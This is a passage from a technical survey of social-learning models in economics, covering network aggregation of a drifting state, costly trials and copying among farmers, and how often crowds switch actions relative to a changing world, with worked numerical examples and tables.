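To see whether these effects need unrealistically large networks, Dasaratha and colleagues calculated equilibria for the social networks of 43 Indian villages. The networks have 212 members and 19 links per member on average. With ρ = 0.9 and σ² = 2 for everyone, the average aggregation error was 0.555. The error fell to 0.470 when they gave a random half of the villagers σ² = 1.5 and the other half σ² = 3, which leaves average precision unchanged.

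This improvement is 6.5 times the standard deviation between villages in the equal-precision case, which reflects only differences in their networks. With equal precision, even the village with the most favourable network did much worse than a typical village with mixed signals. Very small differences in precision brought little benefit. Raising the worse signal's variance by 50%, as in this calculation, produced about half the improvement possible with the most extreme differences.

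The effect on villagers' final estimates is much smaller. By the formula given earlier, their average error variance falls from about 0.84 to 0.83. It falls to about 0.72 for those with better signals and rises to about 0.95 for the rest. Unequal signals are a disadvantage in themselves, and the better use of neighbours' reports only slightly outweighs it.

The 2019 version contains a different calculation, in which villages lose information overall. Dasaratha and colleagues kept σ² at 2 for network members with electricity (92% of the total) and raised it to 5 for the others. In the vast majority of villages, this made the median member with electricity's estimate more accurate than when everyone had σ² = 2.

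Only the networks in these calculations come from data. The signals and the way people reason are assumed, so the results are not evidence of how villagers actually learn.

### People who ignore shared information

Signal diversity helps only people who know how to use it. Dasaratha and colleagues call a person *naive* if she believes her neighbours report only their own private signals. If she has many neighbours, she thinks their average almost exactly matches yesterday's state, so she gives too little weight to her own signal.

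In a large group with ρ = 1 and σ² = 10 for everyone, naive people give their own signals a weight of 0.09, compared with 0.21 for Bayesians. The information in the average naive report is therefore about ten periods old, while the information in the average Bayesian report is about four periods old. The naive group's error variance is 4.85, much higher than the 2.70 of a person who works alone with the best gain. With σ² = 1, being naive raises the error variance only from 0.56 to 0.58.

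When the state is fixed, simple averaging rules can work very well in large networks because old information stays correct. Dasaratha and colleagues proved that when the state drifts and everyone relies on others to some extent, no rule without negative weights can bring anyone's aggregation error close to zero, however many neighbours they have. If many people reported only their own signals, an observer could average them, but those people would learn nothing from anyone else.

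When all weights are positive, people also rely on one another slightly too much. Frongillo and colleagues found this when everyone sees everyone, and it holds in any connected network where somebody has more than one neighbour. Dasaratha and colleagues give the example of 100 people in a circle who each see their two neighbours, with ρ = 0.9. When σ² = 10, people choose a weight of 0.192 on their own signals, while the best common weight is 0.234. When σ² = 1, the two weights are 0.570 and 0.586. Some experiments have found that people trust their own evidence too much, and this tendency could therefore help a group of this kind.

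### How much people need to know

In the model, everyone knows the whole network, the precision of everyone's signals and how the state moves. But a person needs only the variances and covariances of her neighbours' errors to choose her weights. She could estimate them from past reports if the true state later became known, as it does for economic quantities such as employment. Finding the best weights is then close to an ordinary regression of past states on past reports.

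For a villager with 19 neighbours, this means estimating 190 variances and covariances. She would need a long record from a period when the network, the signals and her neighbours' own rules stayed much the same. Such a record is hard to build in a changing world, and impossible to build for questions whose answers take decades to emerge.

In a large network, rougher knowledge can be enough. Suppose the reader in the media example misclassifies a fifth of the outlets in each group. Her averages are then 0.7θ + 0.3s and 0.55θ + 0.45s. If she knows the error rate, she can still recover θ by tripling the first average and subtracting twice the second. If she doesn't know it and calculates 2A − B as before, her error variance is about 0.02, still much lower than the 0.14 from a plain average of all the outlets. Dasaratha and colleagues likewise argue that noisy knowledge of neighbours' precision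 would be enough in large networks.

Being wrong about which group is better informed does far more damage. A reader who swapped the two groups would calculate 2B − A, or 0.25θ + 0.75s, and her error variance would be 0.56, four times that of a plain average. Anti-imitation is therefore risky for anyone who can't tell which sources are better informed.

Dasaratha and colleagues note that experiments on correlated information have found both sophisticated and naive behaviour, depending on the setting. Outside the laboratory, a researcher with records of people's estimates and of the true state could use their model to test which kind of behaviour occurs. Regression would recover the weights people place on one another's estimates, and the researcher could check whether those weights fit Bayesian or naive behaviour.

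## How populations fall behind a change and then switch together, 2021 to 2024

In the network models, people mostly get private evidence for free and report a full estimate. Someone choosing a crop often sees only what a few others chose, and has to spend money or effort to check. Lévy and colleagues analysed such choices in a paper whose final version appeared in *Econometrica* in 2024. They found that people can be no better off on average than if they had nobody to observe, even if the state hardly ever changes. When it does change, the population barely reacts at first, and then nearly everyone switches quickly.

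### Copying when evidence has a price

In each period, a new generation of farmers decides whether to plant the new crop. The generation is so large that individual luck averages out. Each farmer sees what n randomly chosen members of the previous generation planted, but not whether they ran trials or copied. She then decides whether to run a trial at cost c before choosing what to plant. The right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. As before, the state switches with probability ε each period, and farmers don't see it switch. Welfare is the average chance of being right minus the average spending on trials.

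Suppose trials are 80% accurate (α = 0.8) and c is 0.05. A farmer who runs a trial and follows it has an expected payoff of 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75. If she copies instead, her expected payoff is the probability that her sample points to the right crop. She therefore runs a trial if the sample leaves her less than 75% sure, and copies if she is more sure than that. This threshold, p̂, equals α − c when signals have only two values.

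Some farmers must keep running trials in any steady state. If nobody did, past choices would be unrelated to the current state, and every sample would leave a farmer at even odds. A trial would then raise her payoff from 0.5 to 0.75, so she would run one. Lévy and colleagues compare this to the Grossman–Stiglitz paradox in finance, in which nobody would pay to gather information if prices already reflected all of it.

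The argument assumes that a trial is worthwhile for someone who knows only how often each crop is better in the long run. If the new crop were better 90% of the time, farmers with these trials would always plant it and never check, as in the permanent cascade described earlier. *Supplement to "Stationary Social Learning in a Changing Environment"* (Lévy, Pęski and Vieille, 2024) rules out such cases and shows that, in the remaining cases, uneven switching makes little difference to the overall pattern.

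### Watching one person

When each farmer sees one earlier choice, all samples are equally informative. If everyone strictly preferred to copy, nobody would produce new evidence. When change is slow, a steady state is possible only if farmers are indifferent between copying and not copying, so a sampled choice must be right for the current period with probability exactly 0.75.

Let β be the share of farmers who run trials. Those farmers are right 80% of the time and the copiers 75% of the time, so a randomly chosen farmer is right with probability 0.75 + 0.05β. By the next period the state may have switched. The probability that her choice is right for the next generation is

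(1 − 2ε)(0.75 + 0.05β) + ε = 0.75.

With ε = 0.01, this gives β = 0.102, so about 10% of farmers run a trial. The general formula is

β = ε(2p̂ − 1) / (c(1 − 2ε)).

The share of farmers who run a trial is 1% if ε is 0.001 and 56% if it is 0.05. Above about 0.083, everyone runs a trial. Average welfare is 0.75 in every case, the same as if farmers had nobody to observe. As in Rogers' paradox, copying spreads until farmers do no better by copying than by learning alone.

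In this example, the population loosely tracks the state. After a long stable period, about 80% of farmers plant the right crop. When the state switches, only about 20% are right at first. The share then closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 80% each period, so it passes one half after seven periods.

Copying one person can raise welfare when signals vary in strength. Take the signal described earlier, a number between 0 and 1 in which a draw of 0.99 carries odds of 99 to 1. It is right 75% of the time on average, so a farmer who pays 0.05 for it and has nobody to observe gets 0.70. If she is already fairly sure of the state, a weak draw won't change her choice, but a strong one can still correct a mistake. Farmers stop buying the signal once their confidence reaches p̂, which for this signal is 1 − √c, or about 0.776. When changes are rare, average welfare also equals p̂, so observing one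 another makes farmers better off, but only up to that level.

### Watching two people

A second observation should help, because it lets a farmer tell a clear case from a doubtful one. If the two earlier farmers disagree, the sample is *split*, so she is at even odds and runs a trial. If they agree, the sample is *unanimous*, and copying them would seem safe. Farmers with split samples would then supply the evidence, and the others would benefit from it without running trials themselves.

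To see why this fails, suppose everyone does behave that way, and let x be the share of farmers who plant the new crop. The share in the next period is

x² + 2x(1 − x)φ,

where φ is the chance that a trial favours the new crop: 0.8 when it is better and 0.2 when it is worse. The first term counts farmers who saw two plantings and copied them, and the second counts those with split samples whose trials favoured the new crop.

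When few farmers plant the new crop, x² is tiny and the share planting it changes by a factor of about 2φ per period. The share is multiplied by about 0.4 in a period when the new crop is worse and by about 1.6 in a period when it is better, so one period of each leaves the share at about 64% of where it started.

Suppose half the farmers plant the new crop when it becomes the worse one. Twenty periods later, only one farmer in about 39 million still plants it. If it then becomes the better crop, another 37 periods pass before a majority plants it. Each crop is the better one half the time, so over the long run, whichever crop few farmers plant loses more ground while it is worse than it regains while it is better. The population eventually drifts towards one crop for good, even though the better crop keeps changing.

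A unanimous sample then gives no information about which crop is better now. Copying it has an expected payoff of only 0.5 and farmers should run trials instead, so it cannot be an equilibrium for everyone to copy unanimous samples. In equilibrium, nobody who sees a unanimous sample can be more than 75% sure which crop is better, and some of these farmers must run a trial. Average welfare is again 0.75 for any ε above zero.

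When the signal varies in strength and changes are rare, seeing two choices is slightly worse than seeing one. Everyone gets 0.776 when they see one choice. Farmers who see two choices get at most 0.776 if the two agree, and only 0.70 if they differ, because a split sample leaves them at even odds.

### The same rule with a fixed state

In their 2004 paper *Word-of-Mouth Learning*, Abhijit Banerjee and Drew Fudenberg studied a large population when the state of the world is fixed. They showed that, under mild conditions, if each person samples at least two earlier choices, everyone eventually makes the right choice. Lévy and colleagues extend this result from free signals to signals that people pay for.

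In the example, the first generation has nobody to copy, so everyone runs a trial and 80% are right. If later generations copy unanimous samples and run trials when samples are split, the share that is right rises to 90%, 95%, 98% and then 99%. If the sample is a single choice, the second generation copies it and the share stays at 80% permanently. A second observation therefore turns partial success into complete success when the state is fixed, but it doesn't change long-run welfare when the state can switch.

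Long-run average welfare drops from nearly 1 to 0.75 as soon as ε is above zero, however small it is. A population that had just started learning about a state that changes once in a million periods could still do very well for as long as matters in practice. The steady state applies to people who arrive when a practice is already old and can't tell how long ago anyone last had good reason to adopt it.

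### A long lag and a quick switch

Farmers always remain divided between the crops if each observes only one choice, but they nearly always agree if each observes two or more and changes are rare. Lévy and colleagues prove this by asking what a farmer gains from observing a second choice.

A farmer who copied the first person in her sample would be right as often as the average farmer of the previous generation, except for the chance ε that the state has just switched. Seeing a second person's choice can therefore raise her chance of being right by at most ε. When the two choices differ, she can run a trial and be right with probability 0.75, instead of 0.5 if she copied blindly. The two choices can therefore differ in at most ε / 0.25 of samples, or 4% if ε is 0.01, so the population must usually be close to unanimous.

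When the state changes, the consensus follows in two stages. At first nearly everyone sees a unanimous sample and copies it. Farmers who run trials and find that the other crop is now better are too rare to appear in many samples, so there is a long reaction lag. But their number grows by a constant factor each period, and once they are a visible minority, many samples are split. More farmers then run trials, most of the trials favour the newly correct crop, and nearly everyone switches within a few periods.

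For α = 0.8, c = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, a rough calculation gives a lag of around 45 periods after a long stable spell. The share of farmers planting the newly correct crop then rises from 10% to 90% in about eight periods. If changes were ten times rarer, the lag would be about ten times longer, but the switch would still take about eight periods. The lag is shorter if the old consensus formed only recently, and sometimes the state changes back before the lag is over. Farmers agree on the wrong crop about a quarter of the time, which is why a unanimous sample is right only 75% of the time.

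An observer could attribute such a switch to a recent cause when the actual cause is dozens of periods old. Lévy and colleagues suggest in their 2022 working paper that political movements such as the Arab Spring may partly follow this pattern. They mention the shift from MySpace to Facebook as well, but neither example tests the model. People also join a protest or a social network because others are there, which can produce a rapid switch even if nobody learns anything.

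The length of the lag also depends on assuming an infinite population. In the rough calculation, only about one in a billion farmers with a unanimous sample runs a trial. In a real district, the abandoned crop would disappear completely until somebody reintroduced it, so the lag would depend on the size of the population and the habits of a few unusual farmers. A more realistic model would probably still produce the two stages, but probably not the same numbers.

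### Why better evidence can lengthen the lag

Once samples reach three, copying can do better than p̂, but mainly when private signals are weak. Suppose farmers copy unanimous samples and run a trial when the sample is mixed. Near a consensus, almost every mixed sample contains a single dissenter, so the share of dissenters changes each period by a factor of 3(1 − α) while the consensus is right and 3α while it is wrong.

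If the population is to keep changing sides, the growth of dissent in bad times must offset its decline in good times over the long run. That determines how much of the time the consensus has to be wrong. For signals that are more than two-thirds accurate, the share is

−log(3(1 − α)) / log(α / (1 − α)).

With α = 0.7, dissent shrinks by only 10% per period while the consensus is right and more than doubles per period while it is wrong, so the two effects balance if the consensus is wrong 12% of the time. With α = 0.75, dissent shrinks by 25% per period while the consensus is right, and the effects balance only if the consensus is wrong 26% of the time. More accurate trials help dissent grow after a change, but they also shrink it much faster beforehand, so each recovery starts from a smaller minority.

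The table applies this formula with c = 0.02 and very rare changes. Where the formula gives less than p̂, farmers with unanimous samples run just enough trials to raise welfare to p̂.

| Signal accuracy (α) | Dissent per period, consensus right | Dissent per period, consensus wrong | Welfare, three choices observed | Welfare, nobody to observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | × 0.90 | × 2.10 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
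| 0.72 | × 0.84 | × 2.16 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | × 0.75 | × 2.25 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 0.80 | × 0.60 | × 2.40 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.90 | × 0.30 | × 2.70 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Farmers whose trials are 70% accurate do as well as those whose trials are 90% accurate, and much better than those at 80%. Their trials give the wrong answer often enough that farmers continue to see both crops being grown, and hardly anyone has to pay for a trial. The benefit comes from variety in what people do, much as differences in signal precision helped people separate old information from new when they were estimating a drifting quantity. Lévy and colleagues obtained their results for samples of three partly by numerical calculation, which covered costs from zero upwards and showed the same dip in welfare.

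There is less evidence for larger samples. Lévy and colleagues prove that if signals are accurate enough, trials cheap enough and changes rare enough, there is an equilibrium in which welfare is only p̂, whatever the sample size. Their proof uses the condition n²α(1 − α) < 1, which requires an accuracy above about 87% for samples of three, 96% for samples of five and 99% for samples of ten. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the 80% row of the table shows. The published abstract accordingly says that learning is incomplete even with large samples when signals are "precise enough", not that larger samples are useless in general.

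A lone dissenter is also more likely to be right when signals are more precise. In samples of three, a farmer who disagrees with the other two is right about 47% of the time when trials are 80% accurate, 53% when they are 90% accurate, and 58% when they are 99% accurate. At the two higher accuracies, the dissenter is more likely to be right than the majority, because dissent vanishes almost at once when a correct consensus forms but takes several periods to build up when an old one is breaking down. Visible dissent is therefore more likely to occur while the population is leaving an outdated consensus. If signals are accurate but expensive, farmers who see two choices against one may even follow the minority without checking. This slows the formation of a consensus but helps the population respond to the next change.

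Accurate private signals can also hinder social learning when the state is fixed. In *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes*, Danenberg and Wolitzky (2026) study people who see their predecessors' outcomes but not their choices. The choices of well-informed predecessors are harder to predict, so their outcomes are harder to interpret. In this model, learning succeeds when private signals are very noisy and fails when they are very accurate.

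### Why older choices can be worth seeing

Older choices may preserve dissent if it disappears too quickly from recent ones. In Lévy and colleagues' 2022 working paper, each choice the farmer samples comes from a random earlier period, and the farmer doesn't know which. It comes from the previous period with probability ρ, from the one before that with probability ρ(1 − ρ), and so on. The average age of a sampled choice is 1/ρ periods.

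When each farmer sees only one earlier choice, seeing an older one never helps. For example, with ρ = 0.5, α = 0.8, c = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the probability that the state is no longer what it was when the sampled farmer chose rises from 1% to about 2% if that choice is older. The share of farmers who run trials doubles to about 20%, and welfare stays at 0.75.

With three choices, older observations also slow the loss of dissent. When trials are 75% accurate, c = 0.02 and all choices come from the previous period, dissent shrinks by 25% per period in good times and grows by 125% in bad times. With ρ = 0.5, it shrinks by 12.5% and grows by 62.5%. Both changes are slower, but the decline slows more than the growth on the logarithmic scale that matters for the balance. The share of time in the wrong consensus falls from 26% to 22%, and welfare rises from 0.74 to 0.78.

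The welfare gain from older observations depends on changes being rare enough that the population's slower response to them doesn't matter. If the state changed every few periods, old choices would be out of date. The published supplement doesn't repeat the claim that older observations can raise welfare, and reports only that the main results still hold when samples include them.

### What a planner could achieve

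The failure comes from individual incentives, since a planner who could tell everyone when to run trials would do far better with the same information. Lévy and colleagues construct a simple rule in which farmers with a unanimous sample run a trial with a small probability, on the order of ε. The probability rises steadily as the sample becomes more mixed and reaches one when the sample is evenly split. As changes become rarer, welfare under this rule approaches 1, meaning that nearly everyone is right and hardly anyone runs a trial.

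The rule also works well when changes are not especially rare. Suppose farmers see two choices, α is 0.8, c is 0.05 and the state changes every 100 periods. If 1% of farmers with unanimous samples run a trial, a small minority always plants the crop that is currently wrong. When the state switches, that minority grows into a majority in nine periods. About 92% of all choices are right and trials reduce average welfare by only about 0.002, so welfare is about 0.92, compared with 0.75 in equilibrium.

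Nobody would follow the rule voluntarily. When unanimous samples are right more than 90% of the time, a farmer who runs a trial and acts on it lowers her own expected payoff to 0.75. Later generations benefit, because they will see her choice if the state has changed. This is the same herd externality as in the cascade models, but the loss is much larger than in the networks where everybody reported a full estimate. The planner needs only one farmer in a hundred to run a trial when there is no apparent reason to, but in equilibrium far fewer do.

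Giving people more than two options may not remove the problem if they must pay for evidence. In an April 2024 draft of the article, Lévy and colleagues sketched an example in which people announce a probability instead of choosing between two actions, and can pay to learn the state exactly. Everyone copies the last announcement, adjusted for a possible switch, until they are uncertain enough that learning the state is worth the price. Then they all pay at once. With a payoff that falls with the squared error, a price of 0.05 and ε = 0.01, they copy for five periods and pay in the sixth. If changes are rarer, they copy for longer, so they are no more confident on average. This is one equilibrium of one example, and Lévy and colleagues present it as suggestive.

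### When the limit disappears

Copying is limited to p̂ because people eventually become sure enough to stop using their private signals. If signals are free and unbounded, nobody ever stops using them, because even a very confident person might draw a signal strong enough to change her mind. Lévy and colleagues prove that welfare then approaches 1 as changes become rarer, for samples of any size.

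If a signal of varying strength is free and each farmer sees one earlier choice, 91.7% of choices are right when ε is 0.01 and 99.0% when ε is 0.0001. If the signal costs 0.05, welfare can't exceed 0.776 however rare changes become. If it costs 0.001, the limit is about 0.97. Even a small price therefore rules out complete learning in principle, but the loss may be too small to matter. The pessimistic results are most relevant where checking is expensive or the best available evidence is weak.

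The limit with two observations also depends on accurate records of what people did. A 2021 working paper by Eszter Kabos and Margaret Meyer, *A Welfare Analysis of a Steady-State Model of Observational Learning*, studies a steady state in which past actions may be misrecorded. Lévy and colleagues describe its main question as whether people put more or less weight on their private information than a planner would choose. They instead ask how high welfare can go. The questions are connected because misrecording changes how much evidence people produce.

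Suppose that in the example with two observations, each sampled choice has a 1% chance of appearing as its opposite. Even if every farmer plants the same crop, about 2% of samples are now split, and the farmers who see them run trials, so dissent can no longer die out. With a change every 100 periods, a new majority forms in seven periods and welfare is about 0.93, although everyone who sees a unanimous sample copies it. Copying is also the best choice for these farmers, so the arrangement is stable without a planner, and the trials prompted by errors replace the planner's occasional checks.

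This makes the 0.75 result for two observations look fragile. Any steady source of variety that doesn't depend on people's confidence, such as a few farmers who experiment for pleasure, could have a similar effect. The result for one observation is more robust, because misrecording doubles the share of farmers who have to run trials, to about 21%, but leaves welfare at 0.75.

Copying can also make people's choices more informative. In *Informative Imitation* (Antić and Pei, 2026), some people know for free whether a risky action is profitable, and each person sees how many of the last few people took it. Uninformed people who copy adoptions make runs of adoptions longer, and longer runs contain more choices by informed people. Suppose a fifth of people are informed, half have high costs, and each person sees the last two choices. Two adoptions then multiply the odds that the action is highly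 profitable by 1.44 if uninformed people with high costs never copy, and by 1.6 if they always do. Antić and Pei's main model has a fixed state, but they report that imitation still makes herds more informative if the state changes rarely enough. Their model also fixes the number of informed people, whereas in Lévy and colleagues' model people stop paying for information when copying makes them feel sure enough.

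### Reviews of a product whose quality changes

A customer's review gives later buyers more information than the purchase alone. *Social Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Boursier, Perchet and Scarsini, 2022) models buyers who read earlier reviews before deciding whether to buy a product. The buyers reason by Bayes' rule and differ in their tastes. The product's quality can have several dimensions, all covered by the reviews, and may occasionally change. The paper shows that when quality changes, buyers lose little by having to learn it from reviews.

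The contrast with the farmers is largely due to the source of fresh evidence. A farmer who copies adds nothing to what later farmers can learn, because they see only her choice. A customer who buys because of good reviews still finds out what the product is like now and reports it in her own review, without having to pay for a separate test or act against the majority.

Only buyers write reviews, so if a restaurant with a bad reputation improves, nobody can find out until someone eats there. Differences in taste probably help, since a customer who especially likes that kind of food may go despite the reviews. Reviews also lose some of their advantage when results take years to appear, because until then people can see only what others chose.

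## How often a crowd changes its mind compared with the world, 2022 to 2026

Huang (2022), in *The Emergence of Fads in a Changing World*, found that in the cascade model with a switching state, actions change more often than the state in the long run, even though the crowd is slow to notice changes. The revised version of November 2026, *Action Volatility in a Changing World*, adds that actions change less often than private signals do. It also compares this crowd with one in which everyone can see all past signals.

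The set-up is the 1998 model of Moscarini and colleagues, except that someone who is exactly indifferent copies the previous person's action. Each person still acts only once, so an action change means that someone acts differently from the person just before.

It isn't obvious whether a crowd should change its mind more or less often than the world changes. With signals that are 80% accurate (α = 0.8) and a state that changes once every 100 periods on average (ε = 0.01), consecutive signals differ about 32% of the time. Farmers who ignored one another would switch crops about every three periods, mostly because of noise. But cascades suppress switching, and they last longer when the state is more stable. The state can even change and change back during a cascade without affecting anyone's action. The 1992 example by Bikhchandani and colleagues showed excess switching when the state could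 change only once, but it didn't show whether this would persist when the state can change in every period.

### Why actions change more often than the state

Huang's proof starts from the limit on cascade length, K, which is about 19.1 periods in this example. When a cascade ends, the next farmer acts on her own trial. If the trial contradicts the crowd, she switches crops, and her action alone moves the public belief to the other side of even odds.

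The chance of such a switch is always more than 2α(1 − α), or 32% here, which is the chance that two independent signals about the same state disagree. This is because people use their own signals only when the public belief is weaker than a single signal.

If her trial agrees with the crowd, she does what the others did. At worst, this sets off another cascade of the maximum length, so each missed opportunity to switch takes up at most K + 1 periods. The expected number of missed opportunities is less than 0.68 / 0.32, or about 2.1. With one more period for the switch itself, the average time between action changes is less than

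M = 1 + (K + 1)(1 − 2α(1 − α)) / (2α(1 − α)),

which is about 44 periods. The state takes 100 periods on average, so actions must change more than twice as often. The 2022 version used a looser argument and put the limit at 61.

Huang shows that M is less than 1/ε, the average time between state changes, whenever cascades can form. M is the sum of 1 / (2α(1 − α)) and K(1 − 2α(1 − α)) / (2α(1 − α)), which are about 3 and 41 in the example. Each term is always less than half of 1/ε, which is 50 periods here. Slower change lengthens cascades, but only roughly in proportion to the time between changes, so the result holds no matter how rarely the state changes. When changes are very rare, the formula implies that actions change at least twice as often as the state, however accurate the signals are.

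The last step is to turn the limit on the average time between action changes into a statement about their long-run frequency. These intervals depend on one another, so the ordinary law of large numbers doesn't cover them, and Huang uses a version for martingales instead.

During a run of identical signals, the action can change at most once, because once it matches the signals, more of the same signal can't change it. Actions therefore can't change more often than signals in the long run. They change strictly less often because cascades keep recurring, and in each one there is some chance that the signals change while the action stays the same.

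### How large the excess is

The limit of 44 periods is cautious. When a farmer contradicts the crowd after a cascade, the public belief is close to even odds, so the next farmer has nearly a 50% chance of switching back. If the calculation includes this effect and uses the typical cascade length of 18 or 19 periods, actions change about every 28 or 29 periods, or about three and a half times as often as the state.

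In *Essays on Rational Social Learning*, Huang (2024) reports simulations of 100,000 periods each. The next table shows those with ε = 0.05 and the expected number of signal changes.

| Signal accuracy (α) | State changes | Action changes | Expected signal changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 5,081 | 16,766 | about 50,000 |
| 0.75 | 5,100 | 15,240 | about 39,000 |
| 0.90 | 5,096 | 14,252 | about 21,000 |

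Signals that are barely better than a coin toss lead to only slightly more action changes than signals that are 90% accurate. Weak signals change much more often, but they make cascades longer, and the two effects nearly cancel. The ratio of action changes to state changes falls when the state changes faster. With α = 0.51, actions change 3.3 times as often as the state at ε = 0.05 and 2.1 times as often at ε = 0.2.

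Many of these changes are trivial. If one farmer refuses the new crop and the farmers just before and after her plant it, the ordinary count includes two changes. Huang also tried a stricter count that leaves out any change directly following another, so this episode counts once. With α = 0.75 and ε = 0.05, about 8,150 action changes remain, well above the 5,100 state changes.

However, the result does not hold under every reasonable way of counting changes. One alternative is to count only the times when a cascade of planting gives way to a cascade of refusing, or the reverse. With α = 0.8 and ε = 0.01, a new cascade starts about every 20 periods, and about 16% of new cascades reverse the previous one. The settled consensus therefore changes only about once every 125 periods, slightly less often than the state. Most of the extra changes in action are brief departures from a consensus that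 then re-forms. Huang's theorem is about individual actions and does not imply that an established consensus changes more often than the state.

### How a crowd can be both slow and jumpy

Excess switching and the reaction lag both arise because so few people act on their own evidence, though the two seem to conflict. In the example, about 90% of farmers are in a cascade. If the new crop becomes the worse one and stays worse, about 13 more farmers plant it on average before anyone refuses. When a farmer does use her own trial, it alone decides what she does, and it is misleading 20% of the time.

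Suppose the new crop remains the better one for 100 periods and the farmers have settled on it. About six of them act on their own trials in that time, and on average slightly more than one gets a misleading result and rejects the new crop. Each false alarm adds at least two action changes, one away from the better crop and one back. The same crowd can therefore miss a real change for a dozen periods and react several times to changes that never happened.

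The lag that Lévy and colleagues describe arises in a different setting, a very large population. Noise alone cannot overturn a correct majority there, so false alarms of this kind don't show up in the total. Someone who follows decisions one by one should therefore expect more false alarms than someone who follows a large population's average.

### If everyone could see the evidence

Lost information could explain why the crowd changes its mind more often than the world changes, since people see only what others did and not the evidence behind it. Huang tests this by letting everyone see all past signals. Cascades then never form, because later people see each signal whatever its recipient does.

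The person deciding is then in the position of the ideal observer that *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* (Glaze, Kable and Gold, 2015) describes for a state that switches between two values. This observer uses all the past evidence and correctly allows for possible switches, but still has to trade accuracy against speed. Glaze and colleagues found that this tradeoff is most severe when the evidence is weak.

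Public signals can make people switch less or more often. They reduce switching by giving people more evidence, which helps them ignore one misleading signal. They increase it by removing cascades, so people respond to evidence in every period. Huang proves that either effect can be larger.

When signals are weak and the state is stable, public signals lead to more switching. In simulations with α = 0.6 and ε = 0.01, actions change about 50% more often when people can see all past signals (roughly once every 17 periods) than when they see only past actions (once every 25). The state changes once every 100 periods on average, so actions change more often than the state even when all past signals are visible, and lost information can't be the whole explanation for excess switching.

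By a rough calculation, farmers in this example are right about 80% of the time with public signals and 64% of the time with public actions, so the extra switching is worthwhile. Farmers who see only actions switch less often because they spend over 90% of their time in long cascades, which rest on very little evidence. Huang conjectured in a 2024 thesis that someone who saw every signal would switch less often than people who see only actions, but the 2026 result shows that this is not always true.

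The conjecture does hold when signals are very accurate and the state changes nearly as often as a misleading signal arrives. Suppose trials are 99% accurate and the state changes every 133 periods on average. Cascades then last only one period, so about every second farmer acts on her own trial, and an occasional misleading result makes farmers switch and then switch back. These farmers change their action about every 57 periods. If they could see all past trials, they would usually recognise one odd result as a mistake. Huang's formulas imply that they would then change their action no more than about once every 116 periods, which is close to how often the state changes.

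This pattern matches what Hirshleifer and Welch found for firms that forget the reasons for their past decisions. Such firms change course too rarely in stable environments and too often in volatile ones. The exact boundary between the two cases is unknown. Huang also leaves open how often people make mistakes in each case, which matters more for welfare than how often they switch.

### What an observer can infer

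In the earlier example with 21 farmers, the first two plant the new crop after good trials, the next 18 copy them, and the 21st uses her own trial. An observer who sees only the actions wants to know whether the state has changed since the second farmer decided. The table gives the probabilities at three points.

| Which crop is better, then and now | Before farmer 21 decides | If she refuses | If the next two refuse as well |
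|---|---|---|---|
| New crop was better and still is | 79% | 49% | 6% |
| New crop was better but is now worse | 15% | 37% | 70% |
| New crop was worse and still is | 5% | 13% | 24% |
| New crop was worse but is now better | 1% | 1% | under 1% |

When a single refusal follows 20 plantings, it is slightly more likely than not that nothing has changed and the refusal is a false alarm or the correction of an old mistake. After three refusals in a row, which are enough to start a cascade of refusing, an observer can be about 94% sure that refusing is now right. The observer can be only about 70% sure that the world has changed, because in nearly a quarter of such cases the earlier consensus was wrong from the start. An observer who looks for a recent event to explain each new consensus will therefore often look for one that didn't happen.

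Stable behavior is also poor evidence that the state hasn't changed. The 18 copiers' actions don't lower the 16% chance that it has. If the 21st farmer plants, that chance drops to between 5% and 6%, because her action reveals a good trial. Her planting is stronger evidence than the 18 before it combined, but an observer who doesn't know the model can't tell it apart from the copied ones.

A long run of agreement isn't strong evidence that the crowd is right. Even after 200 plantings in a row, the chance that planting is wrong is about 7% at the start of the latest cascade and about 20% at its end. An observer who treated each planting as an independent judgment would be almost certain throughout that planting was right.

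*Quickest Detection with Social Learning* (Krishnamurthy, 2010) studies an observer who must decide when to announce that the state has changed. The state changes once, at a random time. People act in sequence, as in the cascade model, and the observer sees only their actions. The observer incurs a penalty for a false alarm and for each period of delay after the change.

If the observer could see the raw signals, the best rule would be to announce a change once the probability that one has occurred passes a threshold. An observer who sees only actions can never do better on average. In one of Krishnamurthy's numerical examples, the best rule for this observer has three thresholds, so the observer should announce a change at one probability but keep waiting at a somewhat higher one.

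The strangeness arises because the amount the next action reveals depends on the current public belief. If the next person will copy regardless of their private signal, waiting adds delay but no information, so the observer may as well announce the change now. At a slightly different belief, the next person would act on their private signal, and waiting for one more action could be worthwhile. Krishnamurthy also gives conditions under which a single threshold is still best.

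### Where the result can fail

Huang's theorem requires the state to switch equally often in both directions. In the earlier example where the new crop is better 90% of the time, farmers settle into a permanent cascade of planting it, while the state keeps changing nearly twice every 100 periods. A safe third option can stop actions from changing in the same way.

The theorem also assumes that people know how fast the world changes. Suppose farmers with 80% accurate trials believe that ε is 0.001 when it is really 0.01. Their cascades last about 190 periods instead of 19, and a rough calculation gives one action change about every 200 periods, half as often as the state changes. Crowds that underestimate the rate of change can therefore switch less often than the state does, while crowds that overestimate it switch even more often than the theorem suggests. The assumption is demanding, since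 Glaze and colleagues found that people in their experiments learned the rate only imperfectly.

The model also lets people switch without penalty, and everyone sees every earlier action in order. A farmer who has already bought equipment for one crop, or an expert with a public position to defend, has reasons not to switch that the model leaves out. Such reasons would most reduce brief departures from a consensus, which account for most of the excess switching.

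Huang gives business cycles and speculative bubbles as examples of behaviour swinging more than the underlying conditions do. These examples illustrate the idea but don't test it, because prices and investment can also overshoot when people profit from doing what others do. A test would need records of both the true state and people's actions, which are easier to get in a laboratory than in a market.

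## Experiments with people in changing environments, 2002 to 2025

In a laboratory, experimenters set the state, so they know exactly when a group is wrong and how long it takes to recover. Most experiments with a changing state test the evolutionary models. There is much less evidence on cascades.

### Searching alone or copying for free

In *Does Social/Cultural Learning Increase Human Adaptability?*, Kameda and Nakanishi tested Rogers' claim that copying leaves a population no better off. They used a computer game called "Where is the rabbit?", which they had introduced in *Cost–benefit analysis of social/cultural learning in a nonstationary uncertain environment* (2002). In each round, players guess which of two nests a rabbit is in. The rabbit usually stays in the same nest but sometimes moves.

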